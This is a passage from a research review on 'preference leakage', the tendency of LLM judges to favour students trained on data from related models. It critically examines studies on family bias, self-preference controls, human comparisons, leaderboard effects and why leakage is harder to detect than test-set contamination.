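Here $b_c$ is the general strength of family *c*'s answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that they get from judge *j* in particular. The strengths sum to zero over the families, and the extra support sums to zero over the judges and over the families. For a family *f*, comparing its judge's support for *f* with that judge's support for the other three families gives

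$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

and the result still contains the strength $b_f$. Comparing the four judges on the answers of *f* gives

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

and the strength has gone. The preference leakage score uses the same idea, since it compares one student's win rates under two judges.

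| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

The corrected lift is the same for Qwen and Yi, although the obvious test makes Qwen look highly biased and Yi unbiased. The corrected lift averages 6.7 points across the four families, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

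A rough conversion puts this on the same scale as preference leakage. Suppose that each judge adds *d* points to its own family's share in any comparison that includes it. The lift is then 4*d*/3, because the other judges also take *d* points away from family *f* when it faces their own families, so a lift of 6.7 points makes *d* about 5. If two such judges compared two evenly matched students, one would add 5 points and the other would subtract 5, for a score of about 10%. This is close to the 8.9% for same-series judges, so ordinary family preference could be large enough to explain that row. The comparison is approximate because the models, prompts and treatment of ties differ.

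Awuni and colleagues also checked whether judges preferred same-family answers because those answers were better in people's eyes. Two annotators labelled 400 comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers, and they agreed on 266. In a regression on the matched comparisons, the coefficient for a same-family judge was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. The quality differences people saw therefore didn't account for the preference, although annotators who agree only two thirds of the time could miss small differences.

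Predictability accounted for more of the same-family preference. The team recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer, and judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. When the team added this measure to a regression that already controlled for strength, style and length, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61% drop. This doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the preference, because coefficients in this type of regression can change for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. Some other property, such as real quality that the judge detects, could also make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated.

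The direction of the lift is more certain than its size. It was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis of the four families, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the average fell to 3.7.

The experiment also bears on the weak judges in *Preference Leakage*. The Gemma judge changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, which suggests that it mostly chose whichever came first. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, so they did not add to the lift, yet Gemma still had the largest lift of the four. A judge can therefore be very unreliable and still have a measurable family preference, which makes it less likely that unreliability alone explains the 2.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

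### Family preference against human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relied on human ratings throughout. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. The same nine models then rated the answers as judges. The team fitted this regression to the judges' ratings:

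$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

The judge's rating is $\tilde{S}$ and the average human rating is $S$. The term $\delta_j$ adjusts for how lenient or strict judge *j* is in general, $\beta_j$ for how closely it follows human opinion, and $\eta_d$ for which quality is being rated. The brackets equal 1 when the description inside them applies and 0 otherwise. If people rate two answers equally but a judge rates the one from its own family higher, the difference is counted in $\lambda_F$, the family bias.

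Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The result held when they controlled for length and when they replaced the human ratings with ratings by models outside the judge's family. The effects are small in absolute terms, but so are the gaps between most models, whose average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. They note that a difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is about as large as the bias they found in judges' ratings of their own answers.

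The only GPT models in this dataset were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Li and colleagues place in different series. So Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a preference across series, whereas the students in *Preference Leakage* showed almost none. Part of the reason may be that Spiliopoulou and colleagues' judges rated text written by models in the family itself, while Li and colleagues' judges rated a Mistral student's imitation of such text. One weakness of the regression is that it assumes judges and people share preferences for things like style. If GPT judges score a certain layout higher than people do, and GPT models use it often, the regression will count this as family bias even though the judges would score the layout just as highly from any model.

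The Llama results agree fairly well across the studies. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family bias in Llama 3 judges, and Llama 3.1 had the smallest lift in the panel of Awuni and colleagues. In the main preference leakage experiment, Llama 3.3 favoured its own students less than Gemini did. The studies used three different versions of Llama, but their results suggest that the effect depends on the particular model family as well as on how closely teacher and judge are related.

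### Relatedness as shared mistakes

A family name is a crude measure of how alike two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

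$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that the two models pick the same option. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For instance, two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81%. The measure is zero when the models agree no more than independent ones would, and high when they tend to make the same mistakes.

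Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems in 14 subjects. They asked each question twice, with answer options to calculate similarity and without them to get a written answer. Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models right or wrong without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

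Part of the correlation arises because good models are more similar to good judges and also deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for each. The pattern included models from other families, so two models can be related in this sense without sharing a developer.

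The likely mechanism is shared errors rather than a preference for a certain style. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A student could inherit such errors from its teacher along with the teacher's writing habits. But Goel and colleagues studied finished models on questions with definite answers, and their results don't show that students inherit errors from their teachers.

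This kind of similarity could explain why GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 barely disagreed about each other's students, though Li and colleagues didn't measure it. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a judge from another company may become less independent as models improve.

### How much of the training data comes from the teacher

In the main experiment, every training answer came from a single teacher. Developers usually mix several sources, so Li and colleagues also trained Mistral students with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the original synthetic answers. They filled the rest of the 30,000 examples with either human-written data from public collections (OASST, LIMA and MOSS) or UltraFeedback's own answers, which come from various models, including WizardLM and Falcon.

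The preference leakage score rose with the share of answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, with both fillers and on both benchmarks. The team saw no threshold below which the effect disappeared. But even the 10% mixture contained 3,000 answers from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a few hundred end up in a much larger dataset.

Li and colleagues report a strong correlation between the effect and the amount of synthetic data. They call the effect "directly proportional" to the amount, which would mean that half the data produces half the effect, but the correlation doesn't show this. It could be just as strong if most of the effect came from the first few thousand examples or from the last few thousand.

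Some of the increase also comes from the design. If the filler was the same for both students, they shared 90% of their training data in the 10% mixture and only 30% in the 70% mixture. Students that share more training data write more similar answers, so the judges have less to disagree about. With no teacher data at all, the students would be nearly identical and the score would be close to zero.

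This makes the experiment a good test of whether small amounts of teacher data can matter, but a poor guide to their effect on a leaderboard. Models on a leaderboard also differ in base model, size and training method, and these differences may affect scores much more than 3,000 answers do. Still, a small bias could decide the order of two otherwise equal models.

### The size of the student

Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini experiment with 13 students from three families, including Qwen 3 models from 2025. They concluded that smaller students generally produce higher scores.

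| Family | Size | Average | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B | 26.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 24.5% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 23.4% | 30.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 31.1% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 30.6% | 38.0% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 35.4% | 50.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 27.2% | 32.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 27.9% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
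| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 31.8% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.7B | 30.2% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 4B | 24.1% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 8B | 25.7% | 33.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 14B | 25.6% | 31.7% | 19.4% |

Only the Llama family follows the rule at every step. In Qwen 2.5, the 3B model has the highest average, above two smaller models. Its lead comes entirely from its 50.7% on Arena-Hard, since it ranks fourth of the five Qwen 2.5 students on AlpacaEval 2.0. The 14B model also scores slightly higher than the 7B. In Qwen 3, the 4B model has the lowest average, and the 8B and 14B models are a little above it.

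The trend is also modest, with the Llama average falling by 3.4 points from 1B to 8B. The base model matters about as much, since the four students with 7 or 8 billion parameters (counting the original Mistral) range from 23.4% to 27.2%. There is no sign in the table that the effect would vanish in a larger student, but the largest one tested has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

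Li and colleagues contrast this with test-set contamination, which tends to be worse in larger models because they memorise more. They suggest that a small model can learn only the features that recur throughout its training data, such as format, and that a related judge rewards these features. Another explanation is that small students of both teachers often give poor answers, so the judge finds little difference in substance and decides on style. The first explanation implies that small students write more like their teachers than larger students do, whereas under the second they may be no closer in style, but style decides more of the comparisons.

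### A null result with 2026 judges

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan et al., 2026) looked for a similar effect with much newer models. The team was building a coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with example feedback, and the team kept 200 for testing. They trained Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest, holding out a tenth of each set for validation.

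Several judges scored the coaches' feedback on seven measures. They included Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is related to the teacher, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the comparison. If training on Claude's text makes a Claude judge more favourable, the scores it gives should rise relative to GPT's as the training set grows. DeShong and colleagues decided to report a bias only if a measure showed this relative rise for both students.

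The table gives the change in Claude's score minus GPT's from the smallest training set to the largest. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Measure | Change that would indicate bias | Qwen3 8B | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Up | +0.109* | −0.053* |
| Completeness | Up | +0.071* | −0.036* |
| Faithfulness | Up | −0.026 | −0.071* |
| Relevance | Up | +0.002 | +0.015* |
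| Instruction following | Up | −0.042* | +0.002 |
| Safety | Up | +0.003 | −0.066* |
| Hallucination rate | Down | −0.030 | +0.175* |

Of the nine changes distinguishable from zero, three are in the predicted direction and six are in the opposite direction. No measure changed as predicted in both students, so the team found no sign that the Claude judge became more favourable.

This is weak evidence against preference leakage, mainly because Claude wrote every training example in all three conditions, leaving no student without Claude data for comparison. Even the smallest set had 900 examples after validation, and the students went through it three times. If that was enough to teach a student Claude's style, the Claude judge could have favoured all the students equally, and this favouritism would not have grown with more data. Li and colleagues varied the teacher's share of a fixed amount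 of training data, while DeShong and colleagues varied the amount and kept the share at 100%. A student trained on the same scenarios with feedback from an unrelated model would have provided the missing comparison.

Other features of the design could hide an effect or create the appearance of one. The judges used Claude's feedback as the reference when scoring correctness and completeness, so the GPT judge may also have rewarded answers that resembled Claude's. Larger training sets generally improved the answers, and strict and lenient judges can score the same improvement differently. The team trained each student only once per size, so some of the changes may be due to random variation between training runs.

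Faulty answers that ran on until they reached the length limit account for roughly half of the −0.042 in the table, judging by the size of the penalties they received. At the largest size, 11 of the Qwen student's 200 answers did this, compared with none at the smallest. On instruction following, the Claude judge penalised such answers much more heavily than the GPT judge did.

The same study also tested whether judges favour students from their own model family. Qwen3.8 27B judged the Qwen student, Granite 4.2 30B judged the Granite student, and Gemma 4 31B, which belongs to neither family, served as a comparison. Neither the Qwen nor the Granite judge clearly preferred its relative, and the Qwen judge gave the Qwen student lower scores for correctness than Gemma did. Training on Claude's feedback may have replaced much of the style that each student shared with its family. However, many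 scores were close to the maximum, so a preference as small as the ones in *Play Favorites* could have gone unnoticed.

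## What does the related judge respond to, and are the higher scores undeserved?

The definition of preference leakage attributes the related judge's higher scores to "spurious features" such as style, format and wording. Li and colleagues tested this claim by removing these features from the answers before judging, and separately asked people which answers they preferred. Removing any one feature cut the disagreement between judges by less than half. The human preferences suggest that Gemini 1.5 Flash overrates its own student, but they give little evidence that GPT-4o does and no clear evidence that Llama 3.3 does.

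### Judging answers without their style

Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers before the judges evaluated them. One version removed the answers' style, another their format, and a third their wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which had been retired. The table gives the preference leakage score for each version.

| Teachers and judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording removed |
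|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

All six rewritten versions score lower than the originals, so the judges probably respond to how an answer looks and sounds. Removing style lowers the score by almost half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but no version lowers it by even a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair.

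The features seem to overlap. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the reductions of 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points add up to 22.5, more than the original score. Rewriting an answer in a different style probably changes some of its wording and layout too. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions add up to 9.1 points out of 18.8. About half of that pair's score would remain even if the features didn't overlap, unless they have more influence together than separately.

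Removing the wording lowered the score by more than a third for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, nearly as much as removing the format did. For the Llama and Gemini pair, it lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues' conclusion that wording matters little therefore holds for the second pair but not the first.

Some of each reduction may come from the rewriting itself, because Qwen rewrote both students' answers, and two answers in the same Qwen-like prose are harder to tell apart. A model this small may also drop details or introduce mistakes, which would change the quality the judges are supposed to assess. Having Qwen rewrite the answers without removing any particular feature would show how much rewriting alone affects the scores. The wording result for Llama and Gemini is somewhat reassuring, since Qwen rewrote those answers too and the score barely moved.

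Some of the remaining disagreement may come from style that Qwen failed to remove. Some may also come from how predictable the text is to each judge, which accounted for some of the same-family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. A student can also learn from its teacher what to say, such as which option to recommend or when to add a warning, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning would keep those choices.

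*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) provides some evidence that students learn more than style. The researchers post-trained teacher models on collections of opinions, including one about religion, then had them label ordinary task data that contained no explicit opinions about demographic groups. Students trained on these labels picked up their teachers' value preferences. This happened with every teacher, dataset, demographic attribute and student tested, although the transfer was weakest for Qwen3 1.7B. The experiment didn't test how judges score these students, so it doesn't show that a related judge would reward the inherited values.

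### Little leakage in mathematics, much more in programming

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the benchmark questions by type and calculated a score for each.

| Question type | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% |
| Business | 16.5% |
| Daily life | 17.2% |
| Science | 17.3% |
| Writing | 21.0% |
| Other | 23.8% |
| Programming | 31.4% |

*Preference Leakage* concludes that subjective questions produce more leakage than questions with a definite answer. The statement in its discussion that leakage is "more significant in objective questions" is evidently a slip, since it contradicts the figures and the rest of the text.

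Their explanation works for mathematics but less well for programming, which has the highest score. Many programming tasks have several good solutions, but a program still either works or doesn't. Whether the judge can check the answer may matter more. A judge can solve a maths problem and compare its result with each student's, but it can't run code on these benchmarks, so it may rely more on how the code is laid out and explained. The mix of questions could also affect the scores, since programming is probably more common in Arena-Hard than among AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, and the way Arena-Hard treats ties raises its scores. But hard maths questions probably come mostly from Arena-Hard too, and they have the lowest score.

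The judges' stated reasons are less informative. GPT-4o sorted them into nine criteria, and the leakage scores ranged from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness and responsibility. Li and colleagues again see more leakage on subjective criteria, but the range is 4.5 points, compared with 23.7 for question types. Factuality, at 29.2%, is slightly above clarity and richness, which are surely more subjective. One verdict can count under several criteria, which pulls the scores together. A judge's stated reasons may also not be what decided its verdict, since a judge that favours a familiar layout can still describe the answer as more complete.

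### Could the related judge be right?

Suppose Gemini tends to pick brief answers, its student has learned to write them, and many readers like them too. The preference leakage score could then be positive even though Gemini judged every model by the same standard, and the student would have earned its wins by writing in a way some readers prefer. The rewriting experiment can't rule this out, because readers also care about style and format.

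Research on self-preference faces the same problem, since a model may favour its own answers because they are better. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) calls the preference harmless when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when it isn't. To separate the two, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was correct. They also gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely than weaker models to favour the wrong answers they did give.

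Even favouring a wrong answer isn't proof of bias towards oneself. A model that gets a question wrong has probably found it hard, and may be just as bad at judging anyone else's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to pick its own answer over a better one from a reference model. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The difference is

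$$D(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{other}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer to question *x* over the reference model's answer, and $p_{\text{other}}(x)$ is the same probability for the other model's wrong answer. If the judge picks both wrong answers equally often, the difference is zero, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who wrote them.

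Roytburg and colleagues applied this to 37,448 evaluation pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies. The control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. (The abstract could be read as saying that the 89.6% survives, but the introduction and conclusion make clear that it doesn't.) The results for Llama 3.3 70B, which was also a judge in the preference leakage experiments, vary widely by task:

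| Task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 points |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |

The middle column is the first figure minus the published difference. Each row covers only 50 to 63 questions, but the differences on MMLU and MBPP+ are statistically significant. As with preference leakage, the bias is larger in programming than in mathematics. The newest judge the team tested, Llama 4 Scout from 2025, also kept a small preference for its own wrong answers, 6.5 points on a reading comprehension test.

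This criticism applies only partly to preference leakage. Random mistakes can make a single judge seem to favour its own answers, because any vote for its own wrong answer counts as self-preference. But they can't produce a positive preference leakage score on average, because they only narrow the gap between two judges' win rates. Mistakes that a judge and its student share, like those Goel and colleagues measured between finished models, could still raise the score.

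The same control would work for students, using programming questions that GPT-4o's and Llama's students both get wrong and Gemini's student gets right. GPT-4o would compare each faulty program with the working one. If it picked its own student's faulty programs more often than Llama's, the extra wins would be undeserved by any standard that puts working code first. Keeping only cases in which the two faulty programs fail in the same way would also show whether something other than shared mistakes was the cause. Programming suits this test because leakage is highest there and anyone can run the code.

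### When there is no right answer

Much of AlpacaEval consists of requests for advice, letters and explanations, which have no answer key. For such tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes measuring how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality. According to Roytburg and colleagues, who reused the data, the gold judgments came from a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. That panel might be neutral towards the judges in that study, but two of its three models are related to GPT-4o and Gemini, so it couldn't settle whether those models' students deserve their higher scores.

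A judge may agree with people most of the time, but that does not settle the matter either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judge models and finds that their preferences differ, with length affecting three of them but not the fourth, Skywork. Its researchers warn that overall agreement with people can hide such quirks.

Researchers could test whether a judge applies its standard consistently by adding the feature it favours to the other student's answers without changing their content. For example, if Gemini favours its own student's layout, putting the other student's answers into that layout should reduce or remove Gemini's preference for its own student. If it didn't, layout wouldn't explain the preference, and the case for favouritism would be stronger.

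But a consistent standard can still be a poor one. If Gemini rewards a layout that readers find no more useful, its student gains an advantage from learning Gemini's preference, even if Gemini would reward the same layout from any model. We need evidence from human readers to tell whether the student deserves its score.

### What three annotators preferred

Li and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from AlpacaEval 2.0 and had three trained annotators compare the Mistral students' answers, with the majority deciding each comparison. The table gives the win rate of the first student in each row, according to the annotators and each judge on the same questions.

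| Students compared | People | GPT-4o judging | Llama 3.3 judging | Gemini 1.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% | 17.1% |

Gemini favored its own student the most, giving it 12.8 points more than people did against GPT-4o's student and 18.9 points more against Llama's. GPT-4o gave its own student 5.4 and 5.8 points more than people did in its two comparisons. Llama gave its own student 3.0 points more than people did in one comparison and 10.1 points less in the other. Li and colleagues accordingly rank Gemini as the most biased judge and Llama as the least. When GPT-4o's student is compared with Gemini's, Gemini accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two judges, close to the two thirds estimated from Llama's verdicts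 on the full benchmark.

But the judges' scores also differed from people's when neither student was the judge's own. GPT-4o gave Llama's student 10.0 points more than people did against Gemini's, a larger gap than either of those in favour of its own student. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 14.2 points more than people did against Llama's, so some of the extra points it gave its own student in the last row may come from scoring Llama's student lower than people do. The best evidence that Gemini favours its own student is the 12.8 points in the first row, where Llama's student isn't involved.

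With 100 questions, the margins of error are wide. If a judge and the annotators' majority disagree on 30 of them, chance could shift the difference between their win rates by roughly 11 points in either direction. Gemini's win rates all differ from the majority's by more than that, but GPT-4o's and Llama's don't. The sample also differs from the full benchmark of 805 questions, on which Gemini gave GPT-4o's student a 65.8% win rate against Llama's student, about 10 points less than on these 100.

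The annotators didn't always agree with each other either. Their average agreement was 78.6%. If this is the share of comparisons on which any two of them agreed, then all three chose the same answer about 68% of the time, and one disagreed with the other two in the remaining 32%. So in many cases, at least one reader would have agreed with the judge even though its choice counts as wrong under the majority vote. Three people are too few to show how common such preferences are, or whether they differ between groups such as programmers and people who want help with a letter.

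By the majority's standard, some of the wins that Gemini gives its own student are undeserved. This finding comes from one 2024 judge and one small base model. A larger and more varied group of readers might also agree with Gemini's choices more often than these three did.

### Errors in GPT-4's favour

Li and colleagues also measured bias in GPT-4 on existing collections of human preferences, including MT-Bench. They call the measure Error Bias:

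$$\text{Error Bias} = \frac{N_{\text{target preferred, other wins}}}{N_{\text{other wins}}} - \frac{N_{\text{other preferred, target wins}}}{N_{\text{target wins}}}$$

Here "wins" refers to the human verdict and "preferred" to the judge's. The first fraction is how often the judge picks the target's answer when people chose the other one. The second is how often it makes the opposite mistake. Suppose people chose the other answer in 50 comparisons and the judge picked the target's in 15 of them, an error rate of 30%. Suppose also that people chose the target's answer in another 100 and the judge picked the other one in 10 of those, an error rate of 10%. The Error Bias is then 20 points. GPT-4's Error Bias was 17.8 before the team tried any remedies.

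It isn't clear what this number measures, because the study describes the data in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each comparison came from a model that had learned from GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and a student model like these wrote the other. In both descriptions, GPT-4 is the target.

If the appendix is right, the 17.8 reflects GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its student's. This self-preference would lower the student's score instead of inflating it. Two of the remedies fit the appendix's description, since one warns the judge against self-preference and another adjusts the probabilities of choosing "the target versus the student". The figure is therefore at best weak evidence for preference leakage.

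More generally, a fair judge can have an Error Bias well above zero if the target is much the stronger model. In the example above, suppose the judge errs in 5% of clear-cut comparisons and 30% of close ones, whoever wrote the answers. If 80 of the strong target's 100 wins are clear-cut, the judge makes 4 mistakes in those and 6 in the other 20. The weaker model's 50 wins are all close, so the judge makes 15 mistakes in them. The error rates are again 10% and 30%, which gives an Error Bias of 20 points without any favouritism. GPT-4 was far stronger than Vicuna and Alpaca, so if it was compared with those models, much of the 17.8 could have this cause. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used would help here too, with answers from an unrelated model of similar strength replacing GPT-4's.

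### Vicuna's places on the leaderboard

Finally, Li and colleagues looked for an effect on a real leaderboard by comparing models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 judges, with their ranks on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors vote. A model that GPT-4 overrates should rank higher on AlpacaEval. The three Vicuna models (7, 13 and 33 billion parameters) ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there. The judge itself, GPT-4 Preview, ranked one place higher, so the team suggests that preference leakage may affect the leaderboard more than self-preference does.

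The average shift of 1.33 places across the three Vicuna models is four places in total, on a list of 41 models. Any model can move a place or two between leaderboards that use different questions, and a model's rank also changes when GPT-4 misjudges a model ranked near it. A comparison with the usual shift for models with no GPT-written training data would show whether Vicuna's shift is unusual. The three Vicuna models also have much the same training, so they are closer to one case than to three, and the evidence for self-preference comes from a single model.

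The relation between teacher and judge is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues describe Vicuna as distilled from GPT-4 or other models in the GPT series. If its teacher was an older GPT model, the relation would be the loosest they tested, and their own Mistral students had an average score of only 2.8% for that relation.

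## Why is it harder to detect than test-set contamination?

An auditor can look for test-set contamination by examining one model or its training data. Preference leakage depends on how the student's teacher and judge are related, and developers often don't say which model was the teacher. Researchers have found several ways to infer a teacher from a student's outputs, but each needs something that outsiders often lack, such as a list of likely teachers, an earlier version of the student or a secret key.

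### How auditors look for contamination

The simplest way to detect test-set contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions and answers. When the data are private, an auditor can give the model the first half of a test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Another method, which Li and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, is to look for peaks in the model's output distribution. The auditor samples many answers to one question, and if they are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised the answer.

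These methods all look for test items the model has seen, but a student can pick up its teacher's habits without seeing any. If the training prompts don't overlap with the benchmark, a text search finds nothing, the student can't recite the test questions, and its answers to each question don't cluster around a memorised one.

Testing only the student can't reliably detect preference leakage, because the bias also depends on the judge. Suppose GPT-4o overrates its own student and an equally capable, unrelated judge doesn't. The student's weights and answers are the same in both cases, so a test that examines only the student gives the same result for both and must be wrong about one of them.

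Test-set contamination is already hard to detect in current models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that none of the methods it examined could reliably and consistently check whether a model had seen a benchmark if the model had been through several stages of post-training. On commercial models, the methods mostly picked up differences between model families. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can hide the evidence of contamination from earlier fine-tuning. It also found that advanced reasoning models show few signs of contamination even after extensive training on test questions with worked solutions.

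Distillation can also cause test-set contamination. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes how a teacher may write training examples that closely resemble benchmark questions, so the student accidentally learns from paraphrased test items. A student can therefore have both contamination and preference leakage. Finding the paraphrases would help explain why its score is high under every judge, but not why a related judge rates it higher than an unrelated one does.

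### Who taught the student?

To suspect preference leakage, an auditor has to know which model was the teacher, which is the judge and how the two are related. Benchmarks usually name the judge, but the teacher often isn't public, and the auditor can't work out the relation without knowing the teacher.

Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) found in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* that good documentation doesn't fully solve this. They built ModSleuth, which uses the coding agent Claude Code to read a model's technical reports, model cards and code. It lists every model and dataset that contributed to the release, then repeats the search for each of those. For four releases with unusually detailed public records, it found 1,060 dependencies backed by a source. Some chains of dependencies were eight links long, and in several cases the original developers hadn't known about a dependency.

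Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one of the teachers of DR Tulu, an open research assistant, but only indirectly, through a system called ScholarQA. A Claude judge would therefore be related to one of DR Tulu's teachers, though you couldn't tell from the names. Such an indirect link could still matter, since GPT-4o's second-generation students scored about as high on preference leakage as its direct students.

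ModSleuth can find only what developers have declared, so Adhikesaven and colleagues treat its results as a lower bound. A model may seem to have few dependencies because its developer published little. The records are also often vague about versions. For example, a report may name a model family while the code names a specific checkpoint. The version matters because leakage was much weaker when the judge came from an older series than when it came from the teacher's own series.

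Some developers may not know every teacher model behind their training data. They mix datasets from many sources, and text collected from the web now includes a lot of unlabelled chatbot output. Li and colleagues mixed their training data and found that even a small share from one teacher can matter.

Researchers also have few known cases to study because, as Li and colleagues explain, few teacher-student pairs are publicly documented and most leaderboards lack the records needed for a controlled comparison. Calculating a preference leakage score requires two students that differ only in their teacher, and a leaderboard rarely has such a pair. Re-evaluating every entry with other judges would help, but Li and colleagues considered it too expensive.

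### Distillation without permission

Some developers also have a reason to hide the teacher. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

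DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, in which Claude scored work against a list of criteria. A student trained on such data could learn what Claude rewards as well as how it writes. A Claude judge might then favour the student's answers for both reasons, though nobody has tested this.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through request metadata, IP addresses and other signs in its infrastructure, which outside auditors can't see. These records show what a company asked for, but not which of its models it trained on the answers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused.

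OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a US congressional committee that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's description of pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and preference optimisation. Each step can change the teacher's text or add another source, which makes the teacher harder to identify from the finished model.

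Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). They may reduce undisclosed distillation from Claude in future, but they don't affect models that have already learned from it. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the final answers visible, and the students in *Preference Leakage* learned only from ordinary answers.

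### Can judges recognise their students?

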